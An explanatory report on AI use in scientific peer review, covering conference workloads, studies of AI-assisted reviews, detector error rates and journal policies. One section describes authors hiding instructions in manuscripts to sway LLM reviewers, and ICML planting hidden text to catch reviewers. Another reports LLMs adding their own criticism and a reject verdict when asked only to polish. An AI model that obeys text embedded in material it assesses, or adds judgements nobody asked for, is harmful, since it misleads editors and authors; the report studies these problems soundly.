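# Governing AI use in scientific peer review when detectors are unreliable

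## How peer review works and where AI enters it

Peer review is the evaluation of scientific work by other researchers in the same field, usually before publication. Journals and conferences use it to decide what to publish, funding bodies use it to decide what to pay for, and it gives authors criticism they can act on. Nearly all reviewers work unpaid, and many are graduate students, postdocs or junior professors, as Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026).

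Many reviewers now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produce text in response to instructions, for part of this work. Most big computer-science conferences forbid or restrict the practice, but many reviewers ignore the rules. To enforce them, organisers can use AI-text detectors, software that estimates from the wording alone whether an LLM produced a text. Detectors make mistakes, which can lead organisers to accuse honest volunteers of misconduct. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, whose conferences are very large and publish data about their own reviewing.

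### What peer review is for

When the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) announced submission limits for 2027, its chairs began by explaining why they review papers. Their first reason was that the field produces far more research than anyone can read, so somebody has to pick out the findings that deserve wide attention. They also said that review pushes authors to make their work sounder, helps policymakers and businesses judge which results they can rely on, and gives institutions a rough signal for allocating jobs, grant money and computing time.

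The chairs also distinguish between a paper's correctness and its significance. Correctness means that convincing evidence supports the main claims, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check. Significance means that the finding is new and important, which the chairs call entirely subjective, a matter of a community's collective taste. Someone who sees review mainly as error-checking will probably mind AI help less than someone who sees it as the way a field decides what matters.

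Human reviewers do all this rather inconsistently. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another of the large machine-learning conferences, sent some submissions to two separate committees. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, cite the 2021 result, in which the committees disagreed on 23% of papers and about half of the accepted list would have changed if the review had been run again. Claims about how AI affects peer review should take this existing inconsistency as their baseline.

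### How a large conference runs it

In computer science, conferences review and publish full papers, and many researchers rank the best conferences as high as journals or higher. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest. Its 2026 edition had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four programme chairs, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

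Reviewers read the papers and recommend a decision. An area chair oversees the reviews of a set of papers, finds replacements for missing reviewers, runs the discussion and writes a "meta-review" recommending acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs keep decisions consistent across area chairs, and the programme chairs run the whole process. The average works out at about 14 papers per area chair. One area chair, in the blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, reports getting 16, more than they had been given at any earlier conference, and finding the load hard to fit around a job.

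Authors submitted their papers to ICML by 28 January, and reviewers had from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names. ICML told area chairs to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers and ended up with at least three good reviews. According to ICML's reviewer instructions, the review form asks for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, marks out of four for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 to 6, and the reviewer's confidence in their review. The same instructions note that the slow part is often checking whether the paper has substantiated its claims, by going through proofs or checking that the experiments test the hypotheses. Authors then replied to the reviews, reviewers and area chairs conferred, and ICML sent out decisions on 30 April.

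ICML also uses reciprocal reviewers, who are authors required to review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. Under its call for papers, every submission had to name one qualified author as a reviewer, the same person could fill that role for at most two submissions, and anyone with four or more submissions had to review regardless. There were exemptions, such as for papers with no qualified author. Organisers can penalise these reviewers in a way they could not penalise volunteers. If a reviewer fails to deliver or breaks the rules, ICML can desk-reject that person's own papers, which means rejecting them without a decision on their scientific merit. The requirement presumably also brings in people who would rather not review.

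Journals have less leverage over reviewers than conferences do, because a journal editor invites reviewers one manuscript at a time, all year round, and usually has no paper of theirs to reject. Researchers also turn journals down more often. Of the 120 software-engineering reviewers in Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 73 had declined between three and ten journal invitations in the past year, while the median number of conference invitations declined was one or two. Part of the gap arises because one conference invitation covers a whole batch of papers. Grant reviewers judge a plan and the people behind it, because the proposed work has not been done yet. They often sit on a panel that ranks applications against a fixed budget. If a proposal leaks, the applicants could lose their idea to someone else.

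### More papers than reviewers can read

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, an increase of 277%. The aggregator site Paper Copilot lists 9,653 for 2024 and 12,107 for 2025, so submissions roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

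Reviewer numbers have also grown, though faster at some conferences than at others. At ICLR, submissions rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026 and reviewers by 18%, based on the counts on ICLR's fact sheet. AAAI, a general AI conference, tripled its programme committee to 28,000 for 2026, when submissions roughly doubled to nearly 29,000. Organisers can therefore find enough reviewers if they recruit widely enough, but expertise is harder to find. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who served as a reviewer.

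AI accounts for some of the growth in submissions, but ICLR's chairs say much of it came before AI tools could do substantive research work. In their view, a person who cannot verify a paper's main claims can now generate something that looks like a paper.

In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 110 of 120 reviewers named workload and competing priorities as an obstacle to better reviews, and 64 said that their assigned papers were too far from their expertise. Asked what was wrong with other people's reviews of the same papers, 82 picked shallow or very short reviews, while only 20 picked AI-generated ones. The sample is small, mostly senior and European, and the survey attracted people who care about reviewing, but the results still cast doubt on the idea that bad reviews began with ChatGPT. Workload also contributes to AI use. Kim and colleagues found that ICML reviewers who admitted to inappropriate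 or borderline use often blamed the number of papers and the lack of time.

### From correcting spelling to writing the review

"Using AI" in a review covers a wide range of things. The table runs from the lightest use to the heaviest.

| Use | What the tool receives | What the reviewer still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | The draft review | All of the content and nearly all of the wording |
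| Translating | A draft in the reviewer's own language | All of the content, but not the English phrasing |
| Polishing | The draft review | The content, so long as the LLM adds none |
| Explaining the paper | The manuscript, or questions about it | The assessment, which now rests partly on the LLM's explanations |
| Expanding notes | The notes and often the manuscript | The main points, but not the detail under them |
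| Writing the whole review | The manuscript and the reviewing guidelines | At most a final check |

Reviewers use LLMs more often for light tasks, such as editing, than for heavier ones, such as drafting a review. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 ICML reviewers and area chairs of both ranks in July 2026, after the review process had ended. Among reviewers who had used an LLM, 73.8% had used it to edit or polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to look at related work. Among all respondents whose assigned policy allowed some LLM use, 22.8% had used it to expand notes into full text and 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review. These answers are self-reported, and the survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught breaking its rules, so the heavier uses may be more common than reported here.

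An AI-polished review is one whose content a person wrote and whose wording an LLM improved. But the LLM sometimes changes the content too, as Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They gave LLMs human reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked for better grammar and clarity. The LLMs added new criticism when the prompt included the manuscript, lacked an explicit instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. A reviewer who submits such a text without rereading it is submitting opinions that no person formed. In the paper's worked example, the human reviewer had written that some of the results looked good, while admitting to not being an expert in the area. The "polished" version contains the words "Decision: Reject" and a request for more detailed ablation studies,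 experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

Help with understanding comes before the reviewer has an opinion, which makes its influence harder to trace. ICML's permissive rules for 2026 let reviewers ask an LLM clarifying questions about a paper but not ask for a summary. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that summarising would undercut the aim of keeping human assessment central. The distinction is thin, because the answers to ten clarifying questions can add up to a summary, and a wrong answer directly affects the reviewer's judgement. One respondent in the ICML survey admitted to having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

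Using an LLM to expand a reviewer's notes into a full review is the main borderline case. Saha and colleagues simulated this by extracting the key points from human reviews and having an LLM elaborate on them with access to the paper. The points averaged 163 words and the resulting reviews 679. A person had decided what to praise and criticise, but the LLM supplied most of the supporting argument. The researchers call such reviews mixed, yet count them as violations of a polishing-only policy, which lets LLMs improve a review's wording but not supply its content. ICML's permissive rules did not explicitly cover the practice.

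Some area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, also use AI. Of the 160 who answered the ICML survey, 75 had used an LLM for their duties, mostly to polish their writing or synthesize several reviews. ICML's instructions to area chairs rule out generative AI "in any form", but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Whichever is right, evidently not everyone knew of a ban.

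### Leaks, delegated judgement and bad reviews

A venue that objects to AI in reviewing may be objecting to any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Using AI in peer review may leak unpublished work. Reviewers receive manuscripts in confidence, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* obliges them to protect the authors' ideas. Pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. The amount of AI use is a poor guide to this risk. A reviewer can have AI polish every sentence of a review without exposing the manuscript, but may expose the whole paper by asking a single question about a theorem.

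A venue may object to delegation because it believes authors are owed the judgement of a peer. That objection would stand even if the LLM ran on the reviewer's own laptop and wrote an excellent review. Or the venue may want to prevent bad reviews, such as those with invented references, generic complaints or only two dismissive lines, whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

ICML's 2026 policy on LLM use covers all three in separate clauses. Reviewers under the permissive rules may put submissions only into tools that limit data retention and do not train on what users enter. They may not delegate "judgement and critique". Under either set of rules, reviewers are responsible for everything in their reviews and face penalties for hallucinated content and possibly for low quality.

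A detector responds to wording and measures none of these. Suppose a reviewer uploads a manuscript to a public chatbot, asks for the paper's weaknesses and writes them up in her own words. She has leaked the paper and delegated the judgement, but a detector will most likely pass her review as human. A second reviewer reads the paper closely, forms his own view and has an LLM tidy his English without showing it the manuscript. His review is more likely to be flagged. A third reviewer writes three careless lines without using AI, so there is no AI text for a detector to find. SIGOPS's *The role of LLMs in academic reviewing* makes a related point against blanket bans, that many poor reviews come from overburdened people who haven't misused any tools.

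Better evidence that a reviewer used an LLM would not show whether the review was any good. In March 2026 ICML penalised reviewers who had used LLMs after agreeing not to, relying on a test other than a detector. In the announcement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

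### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a venue that allows reviewers to use LLMs only for polishing receives 100 reviews. LLMs wrote 20 of them outright, and people wrote the other 80, so the base rate, the share of reviews that violate the policy, is 20%. The organisers' detector flags 18 of the 20 violations and 4 of the 80 honest reviews.

The 18 are true positives, and the true positive rate is the share of real violations that the detector flags, which here is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The 4 are false positives, and the false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding reviews that the detector flags, which here is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Of the 22 reviews flagged, 4 were flagged by mistake, so 18% of the accusations are wrong, not 5%. That proportion depends heavily on the base rate. If nobody had broken the rule, a detector with the same false positive rate would be expected to flag 5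 of the 100 reviews, and all of those flags would be wrong.

A detector's error rates depend on the venue's rule as much as on the software. Suppose that 30 of the 80 human reviewers had polished their text with an LLM, and that all 4 false positives were among them. If the venue switches to a no-LLM policy, which forbids any use, the same reviews now include 50 violations, and all 22 flags are correct. The false positive rate drops from 5% to zero, but the true positive rate also drops, from 90% to 44%, because 28 of the 50 violations go undetected.

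## What AI assistance does to the quality of reviews

A venue that restricts AI to protect review quality should have some evidence that AI lowers it. That evidence is hard to collect because people disagree about which reviews are good. Researchers have mostly measured narrower things, such as the scores reviewers give, the number of different problems they collectively find, or the share of their criticisms that experts accept. The studies also differ in what they count as an AI review. In some, an LLM wrote the whole review for an experiment. In others, a detector flagged a review that a real reviewer submitted, and the LLM may have done anything from polishing the text to writing all of it.

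### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used this data to study whether AI-assisted reviews change a paper's chances of acceptance. They ran GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, on all 28,028 reviews from 2024 and counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of having a human author. The same cut-off wrongly flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT.

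In a comparison of ICLR reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted reviews scored an average of 0.14 points higher than the human ones on a scale of 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted and a human review of one paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

"The AI Review Lottery" tested whether AI-assisted reviews affected ICLR's decisions by pairing papers that had exactly one such review with similar papers that had only human reviews. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all their scores matched except one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one whose three human reviewers gave 6, 5 and 7. Across about 2,580 pairs, ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. The gap was 4.9 points where the shared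 scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the acceptance threshold. Because the last score could differ within a pair, much of the gap presumably comes from AI-assisted reviewers giving higher scores, not from more persuasive text. About half of all submissions had at least one review flagged as AI-assisted.

It is less certain whether AI caused the higher scores. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out AI users having happened to get better papers, but the reviewers who used AI may have differed from those who didn't. Liang, Izzo and colleagues, in work summarised in *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), estimated that LLM use was higher in reviews written near the deadline or with low stated confidence, and among reviewers who engaged less with authors' replies. A rushed reviewer who is unsure of the subject might give generous scores even without using AI.

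The acceptance result is more fragile than the score result. The researchers calculated in an appendix to the preprint that a very slight hidden difference between paired papers could undo the finding for borderline papers. If some unmeasured factor gave one paper in a pair a 52% chance of being the one with the AI-assisted review, instead of 50%, the gap might no longer be statistically significant. Borderline papers were also the only one of seven score groups with a significant gap, and their p-value of 0.024 would not be significant after the usual correction for seven tests, although there was good reason to expect the effect near the threshold. The researchers called the design "quasi-experimental" in 2024 and dropped that word from the published abstract, but they kept the word "impact".

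ICML randomly assigned reviewers to a ban on LLM use or to a rule allowing limited use, and Kim and colleagues found that the assignment had almost no effect on scores or decisions. The experiment tested the effect of the rules rather than of AI use itself, and many reviewers broke the rules.

Even if AI does raise scores, the reviews may not be worse. Nobody knows the correct scores for these papers, and the human reviewers may have been too harsh. Russo and colleagues have good evidence that the flagged reviews were slightly more lenient, weaker evidence that AI caused the leniency, and no evidence about the quality of the reviews.

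### Reviewers who make the same points

Venues ask several people to review a paper partly because each is likely to notice something different. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found that only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms matched one in another's review of the same paper.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured whether this variety is shrinking. He had an LLM read each review and list the separate problems it raised, counting as one problem anything the authors could answer with a single fix. A second pass grouped the lists for each paper, so that two reviewers who asked for the same missing comparison in different words counted as raising one problem. For any two reviews, the measure is:

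overlap = number of shared problems ÷ number of problems in the shorter list

If one reviewer raises four problems, another raises ten, and they have one in common, the overlap is 25%. Gusev averaged this overlap over all pairs of reviews of each paper, and then over papers.

At ICLR, the average overlap was between about 9% and 11% from 2020 to 2025, then reached 12.0% for the 2026 conference and 21.3% for 2027. The last two figures are directly comparable only with each other, because Gusev collected those reviews during the discussion phase and had final versions for the earlier years. Reviewers listed about as many problems in 2027 as in 2026, but a third review added on average 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, and slightly at NeurIPS.

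To test whether AI use was related to the overlap between reviews, Gusev ran the MELD detector on them and compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 in 2026–2027. In five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points. These differences are substantial, since unflagged pairs overlapped by only 9.0% in 2025.

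Gusev also tested two alternative explanations. First, reviews in the same LLM style might be easier to match. The overlap between pairs of old human reviews rose by 0.5 points when an LLM polished them and by 0.9 when it rewrote them from an outline of each review. Second, MELD might be more likely to flag reviewers who make common criticisms anyway. When he treated the highest-scoring 45% of reviews from before ChatGPT as flagged, the gap disappeared or reversed.

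The rise from 2026 to 2027 is harder to explain than the gap within papers. Overlap also grew among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev associates 5.6 of the 9.3 points with flagged reviews but states that this is not an estimate of what LLMs caused. Some of the unflagged reviewers may have reworded points that an LLM gave them. ICLR also changed its form for 2027 to ask for "critical" weaknesses, which may have steered reviewers towards the same main problems. LLMs did all the extracting and grouping, and Gusev checked the extraction against human labels but had none for the grouping.

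There is also a sign that LLMs are supplying the content of reviews. Ghosh and colleagues, whose work Gusev cites, found that LLM reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms aimed at the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027.

Overlap matters because an area chair who reads the same objection in three reviews will normally treat it as the view of three people. If all three reviewers got the objection from similar LLMs, it is closer to one opinion. A rule meant to prevent this should restrict where reviewers get their criticisms, since using an LLM to polish the writing barely changes the overlap.

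One AI reviewer on a panel does little to narrow the range of criticisms, but additional AI reviewers often repeat the first. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that an AI review covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human did. But when they paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two humans.

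### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The strongest evidence that AI reviews can be good comes from the same study, in which Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and others came from three AI agents that could open the supplementary files and run code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, then whether it came with enough evidence.

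The GPT-5.2 agent's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36.2% for the worst. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 53.1% and 50.2%, not significantly different from the best human reviewers. The best human reviewers did better on correctness alone, with 92.3% of their criticisms judged correct, compared with 82–86% for the AI agents.

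Two features of the design probably helped the AI. First, the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit let the agents leave out their weaker points, although the researchers regard it as a stricter bar for the AI. Second, the AI criticisms followed a fixed format with quoted evidence, so raters could probably tell which criticisms came from the AI. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

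The scientists' comments show that the agents' most common mistake was applying general standards without knowing what a field considers normal. One agent criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, although CERN collaborations ordinarily keep that material internal. Another wrote that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in its climate models, although the authors had described their correction for it, with an equation. The agents did best at tedious work such as checking statistical assumptions and comparing a paper with its code. One scientist admitted to not regularly checking the code because it takes too long.

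Ratings like these depend on the rater. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by planting errors in known locations. They made four copies each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They left one copy of each paper unchanged and had an LLM add four errors to each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between sections. The errors ranged from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages adding up to more than 100). The final set contained 357 errors, each approved by an automatic check.

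Three LLMs from different companies then read each AI review and voted on whether it had identified the planted errors. Uncertain cases went to another round with the full paper attached. The LLMs agreed with each other in over 90% of cases, but the researchers compared them with a human on only one paper.

| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
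| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical (the researchers' own system) | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B (small model trained on reviews) | 1.1% | 1.7% |

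The results vary enormously. A reviewer who pastes in a paper and asks for a report is doing much the same as the one-sentence prompts in the table, whereas the detailed prompt ran to 978 lines. Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to catch. Skepthical, which downloads and reads the cited papers, caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the best ones can probably now find more errors than the table shows.

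Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of each AI reviewer's complaints about the clean copies that were clearly false. They call this a false positive rate, but it can't be compared with a detector's false positive rate because it is a share of complaints. Excluding two small open models, every system's rate was below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, most were below 10%, but the three models with the detailed prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, the judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A component of Skepthical, the researchers' own tool, checked the mathematics complaints, so the tool helped judge its competitors.

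The benchmark did not include human reviewers, who might not have done well. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. Reviewing also involves judging whether a result is new or important, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether an AI can do that.

### Swaying an AI reviewer

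AI reviewers can also respond to things that should not affect a paper's score. Baumann and colleagues (2026) had software rewrite 60 randomly chosen papers, mostly in style and without adding experiments. The AI reviewers' scores went up, according to the summary in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026). Clearer writing may deserve some credit, but an author who can raise a score with an automatic rewrite has little reason to run another experiment. The summary also mentions a test of twelve models, most of which rated papers higher than human reviewers did, which fits the leniency at ICLR.

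Authors can also put text in a manuscript meant for the LLM rather than a human reader. This can work because an LLM receives the paper and the user's request as one body of text and does not reliably distinguish the material it should assess from the instructions it should follow. The 2024 preprint of *The AI Review Lottery* warned that authors might try this or tailor their writing to suit popular models.

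In 2026, ICML's organisers used this weakness to identify several hundred reviews by people who had given a paper to an LLM against the rules, by hiding instructions in submitted papers. These instructions did not harm the papers' scores, but they got into the reviews and the reviewers did not remove them, and an author's instructions could get through in the same way.

An author can use text in the manuscript to sway a review if the reviewer submits an LLM's assessment of the paper, but not if the reviewer reads the paper, forms a view and has an LLM tidy the draft without showing it the manuscript. If several reviewers of a paper rely on similar models, one piece of text might sway all of their reviews, and the area chair would see a consensus.

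### Better reviews or just longer ones

Supporters of AI assistance can cite other evidence besides the expert ratings of AI criticisms. At ICML, area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive rules slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and at ICLR 2025, LLM feedback made human reviewers' comments more specific. AI reviews can also be very precise about where a problem lies. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that GPT reviews of ICLR papers referred to numbered figures about 30 times each, compared with 0.5 times for human reviews.

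The choice of model and prompt matters too. In the same counts, 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, an open model from Meta, contained stock praise such as "well-written" or "valuable contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. The Llama reviews also hardly ever pointed to a figure. In *PeerCheck* (2026), which used older models, human raters gave high marks to 67% of human reviews and 32% of LLM reviews. A better prompt raised the LLM share to 60%.

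Most of these ratings are flawed because people mistake length for quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues demonstrated this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) with a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They took ten real reviews and padded them by hand, repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and spelling out the multiple-choice answers. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs either the short or the long version.

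The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the short versions 3.73. Readers thought the padded reviews covered more, supported their claims better and showed a better understanding of the paper. Area chairs also scored them higher, though by a smaller margin than reviewers did (0.39 points against 0.58).

LLMs produce fluent text effortlessly, so they could easily benefit from a bias towards longer reviews. Reviews under ICML's permissive rules were 5.5–7% longer, and Kim and colleagues found that length explained part of these reviews' higher ratings. Goldberg's padding nearly tripled the length of reviews, so the bias at ICML should be much smaller, but the improvement it might explain was also much smaller. Kim, Yoon and colleagues' ratings of individual criticisms are less vulnerable to this bias because padding does not make a false criticism true, though the quoted evidence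 attached to the AI's criticisms may have impressed some raters.

Authors' ratings of the reviews they receive are an even less reliable measure of quality. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews of similar length that outsiders had rated about equally, with one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. If AI-assisted reviews are both longer and more lenient, authors will tend to like them regardless of their content.

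Ratings of reviews are somewhat informative about quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older medical-journal experiment in which researchers sent reviewers a made-up manuscript with known flaws, and the editors' ratings of the reviews rose somewhat with the number of flaws found. But a venue that wants to know whether AI helps its reviewers would learn more by having experts check a sample of criticisms, or by counting the planted errors reviewers catch, than by asking people to rate the reviews.

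## Choosing what reviewers may do with AI

A venue has to decide which tasks reviewers may give to an LLM, what material they may put into it, and whether they must disclose using it. Kim and colleagues compared the 2025 and 2026 rules of computer-science conferences and a few general-science journals. Some venues banned LLMs. Many allowed them only for correcting and clarifying language, while others also allowed help with background concepts or with checking proofs. A smaller number, including ICLR, prohibited no specific use but expected reviewers to disclose how they used LLMs and take responsibility for the result. All the venues expected reviewers to form their own judgement and keep papers out of tools that might leak them.

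ICML 2026 ran two rules on reviewers' use of AI side by side and randomised some of the assignments, which produced the best evidence so far on the effects of such rules.

### Keeping manuscripts confidential

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibits grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or formulate critiques, on grounds of confidentiality (*The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). Reviewers also sign an agreement not to put content from an application or a critique into an online AI tool, so they can't use an online chatbot to polish a critique. NIH argues that a useful critique requires a lot of detail from the application, and that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends that detail or who will see it later. Reviewers who need assistive technology can get an exception if they tell the responsible official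 beforehand.

Medical journals often follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a manuscript is the authors' "privileged communication", and reviewers should not upload it to a system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. ICMJE otherwise leaves the choice to each journal. According to its *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission first, and should disclose any use of AI.

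The big publishers agree that reviewers should keep manuscripts out of public chatbots but disagree about secure tools. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, forbids reviewers from putting any part of a manuscript into any AI tool. The ban includes "private" tools, which do not share what users enter, train on it or keep it longer than the service requires. Elsevier reasons that uploading still gives unpublished research to a third party. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* allows secure or institutionally approved tools and accepts "limited use of manuscript content" in them, depending on the tool's data policies. Journals run by a learned society may have to adopt their publisher's rule, as the AATS, a society of thoracic surgeons, does in *Use of artificial intelligence in the peer review process*.

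Elsevier's argument doesn't apply to an LLM that runs on the reviewer's own computer, because no third party receives anything. Banning local LLMs therefore needs another justification. Hoch, the head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, lists several in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025), including less rigorous assessment, reviewers passing off AI output as their own, and easier manipulation of reviews by paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers). Hoch also explains that publishers use AI on manuscripts while forbidding reviewers to do so because a journal can control where its in-house tool sends data. In *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (2026), Panda reports that Elsevier is developing AI support for reviewers inside its own editorial system.

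A draft review can also leak a paper's ideas. The guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the Association for Computational Linguistics' shared reviewing system, forbid reviewers from uploading their reviews to a tool that doesn't protect privacy, even to improve the English. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets reviewers put a draft into such a tool if they first remove confidential content and anything that would identify the paper, its authors or the reviewer. This is hard to do, because a specific criticism usually describes the work. ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, bans any use of LLMs in reviewing. Its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* gives the risk of a draft leaking ideas as one reason. Another is that reviewers are supposed to destroy their copies of a paper afterwards, and ISCA could hardly check that every copy was gone once an AI company had one too.

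Organisers can't see which account or privacy setting a reviewer used. Before ICML 2026, Agarwal and colleagues admitted that its requirement to use privacy-compliant tools could not realistically be enforced, and said they would trust reviewers on this as they always had on confidentiality. In the survey afterwards, only 16.2% of the answers that specified a type of account named an enterprise or university licence. Many of the other accounts may have had training on user data switched off, which ICML accepted, but Kim and colleagues could not tell.

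Organisers can also break confidentiality when they use AI-text detectors. Springer Nature warns that some detectors keep uploaded texts and train on them, so a venue should check a detector's terms as carefully as it expects reviewers to check a chatbot's.

| Venue or body | Polishing the review | Putting the manuscript into an AI tool | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Forbidden | Forbidden | Signed promise not to upload |
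| Elsevier | Private tools only | Forbidden | Required, except for basic spelling and grammar checks |
| Springer Nature | Allowed | Limited content, in secure tools | Expected |
| ICMJE | Up to the journal | Only with assured confidentiality or explicit permission | Expected |
| ACM | Allowed, with confidential content removed for public tools | Forbidden | Not required |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Allowed | Privacy-compliant tools only | Not required |

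### Banning LLMs altogether

The best argument for a no-LLM policy is that it leaves the least to interpretation. Reviewers don't have to decide whether a series of clarifying questions amounts to asking for a summary, and organisers only have to show that someone used an LLM, not what they used it for. Allowing any use makes enforcement harder. Agarwal and colleagues hesitated to allow polishing at ICML because it would stop them from relying on certain detection tools. A ban is also easy to explain to authors who want people to judge their work.

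Besides ISCA, the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned LLMs in 2026, and Hoch lists the journal *Science* among those that forbid generative AI in review.

Even a ban needs exceptions, because ordinary software now contains LLMs. ICML's ban excused "inadvertent use" in web search and in spelling or grammar checkers. This exception clearly covers a reviewer who glances at an AI summary above search results, but it may not cover one who accepts a grammar checker's rewrite of every sentence.

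To enforce a ban, organisers need evidence that a reviewer used an LLM for any purpose, such as an admission, chatbot text left in the review, or a hidden phrase from the manuscript. Detectors suit a ban better than any other rule because every correct flag identifies a violation, but they still flag some reviews written without an LLM. A ban also burdens honest reviewers. In ICML's surveys before the conference, about 40% of respondents said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing.

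### Allowing polishing only

A policy that allows AI only for polishing language helps reviewers who know the science but write slowly in English, and polishing does little to make different reviewers raise the same points. *Nature*, *PNAS* and ACM conferences such as CHI let reviewers use LLMs only for help with language. PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use AI to edit or translate their own comments. Elsevier's rule is similar but also allows a background literature search.

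This is probably the hardest of the rules to enforce. Organisers have to tell whether an LLM wrote a review or only reworded it, and detectors often confuse the two. The best evidence would be the reviewer's own draft or a record of the chat. Elsevier asks authors who use AI to keep their prompts, outputs and drafts and to produce them if an editor asks, but its rules for reviewers don't require this. A venue could ask the same of its reviewers, which would help honest ones clear themselves, but a dishonest reviewer could also ask an LLM for a convincing rough draft.

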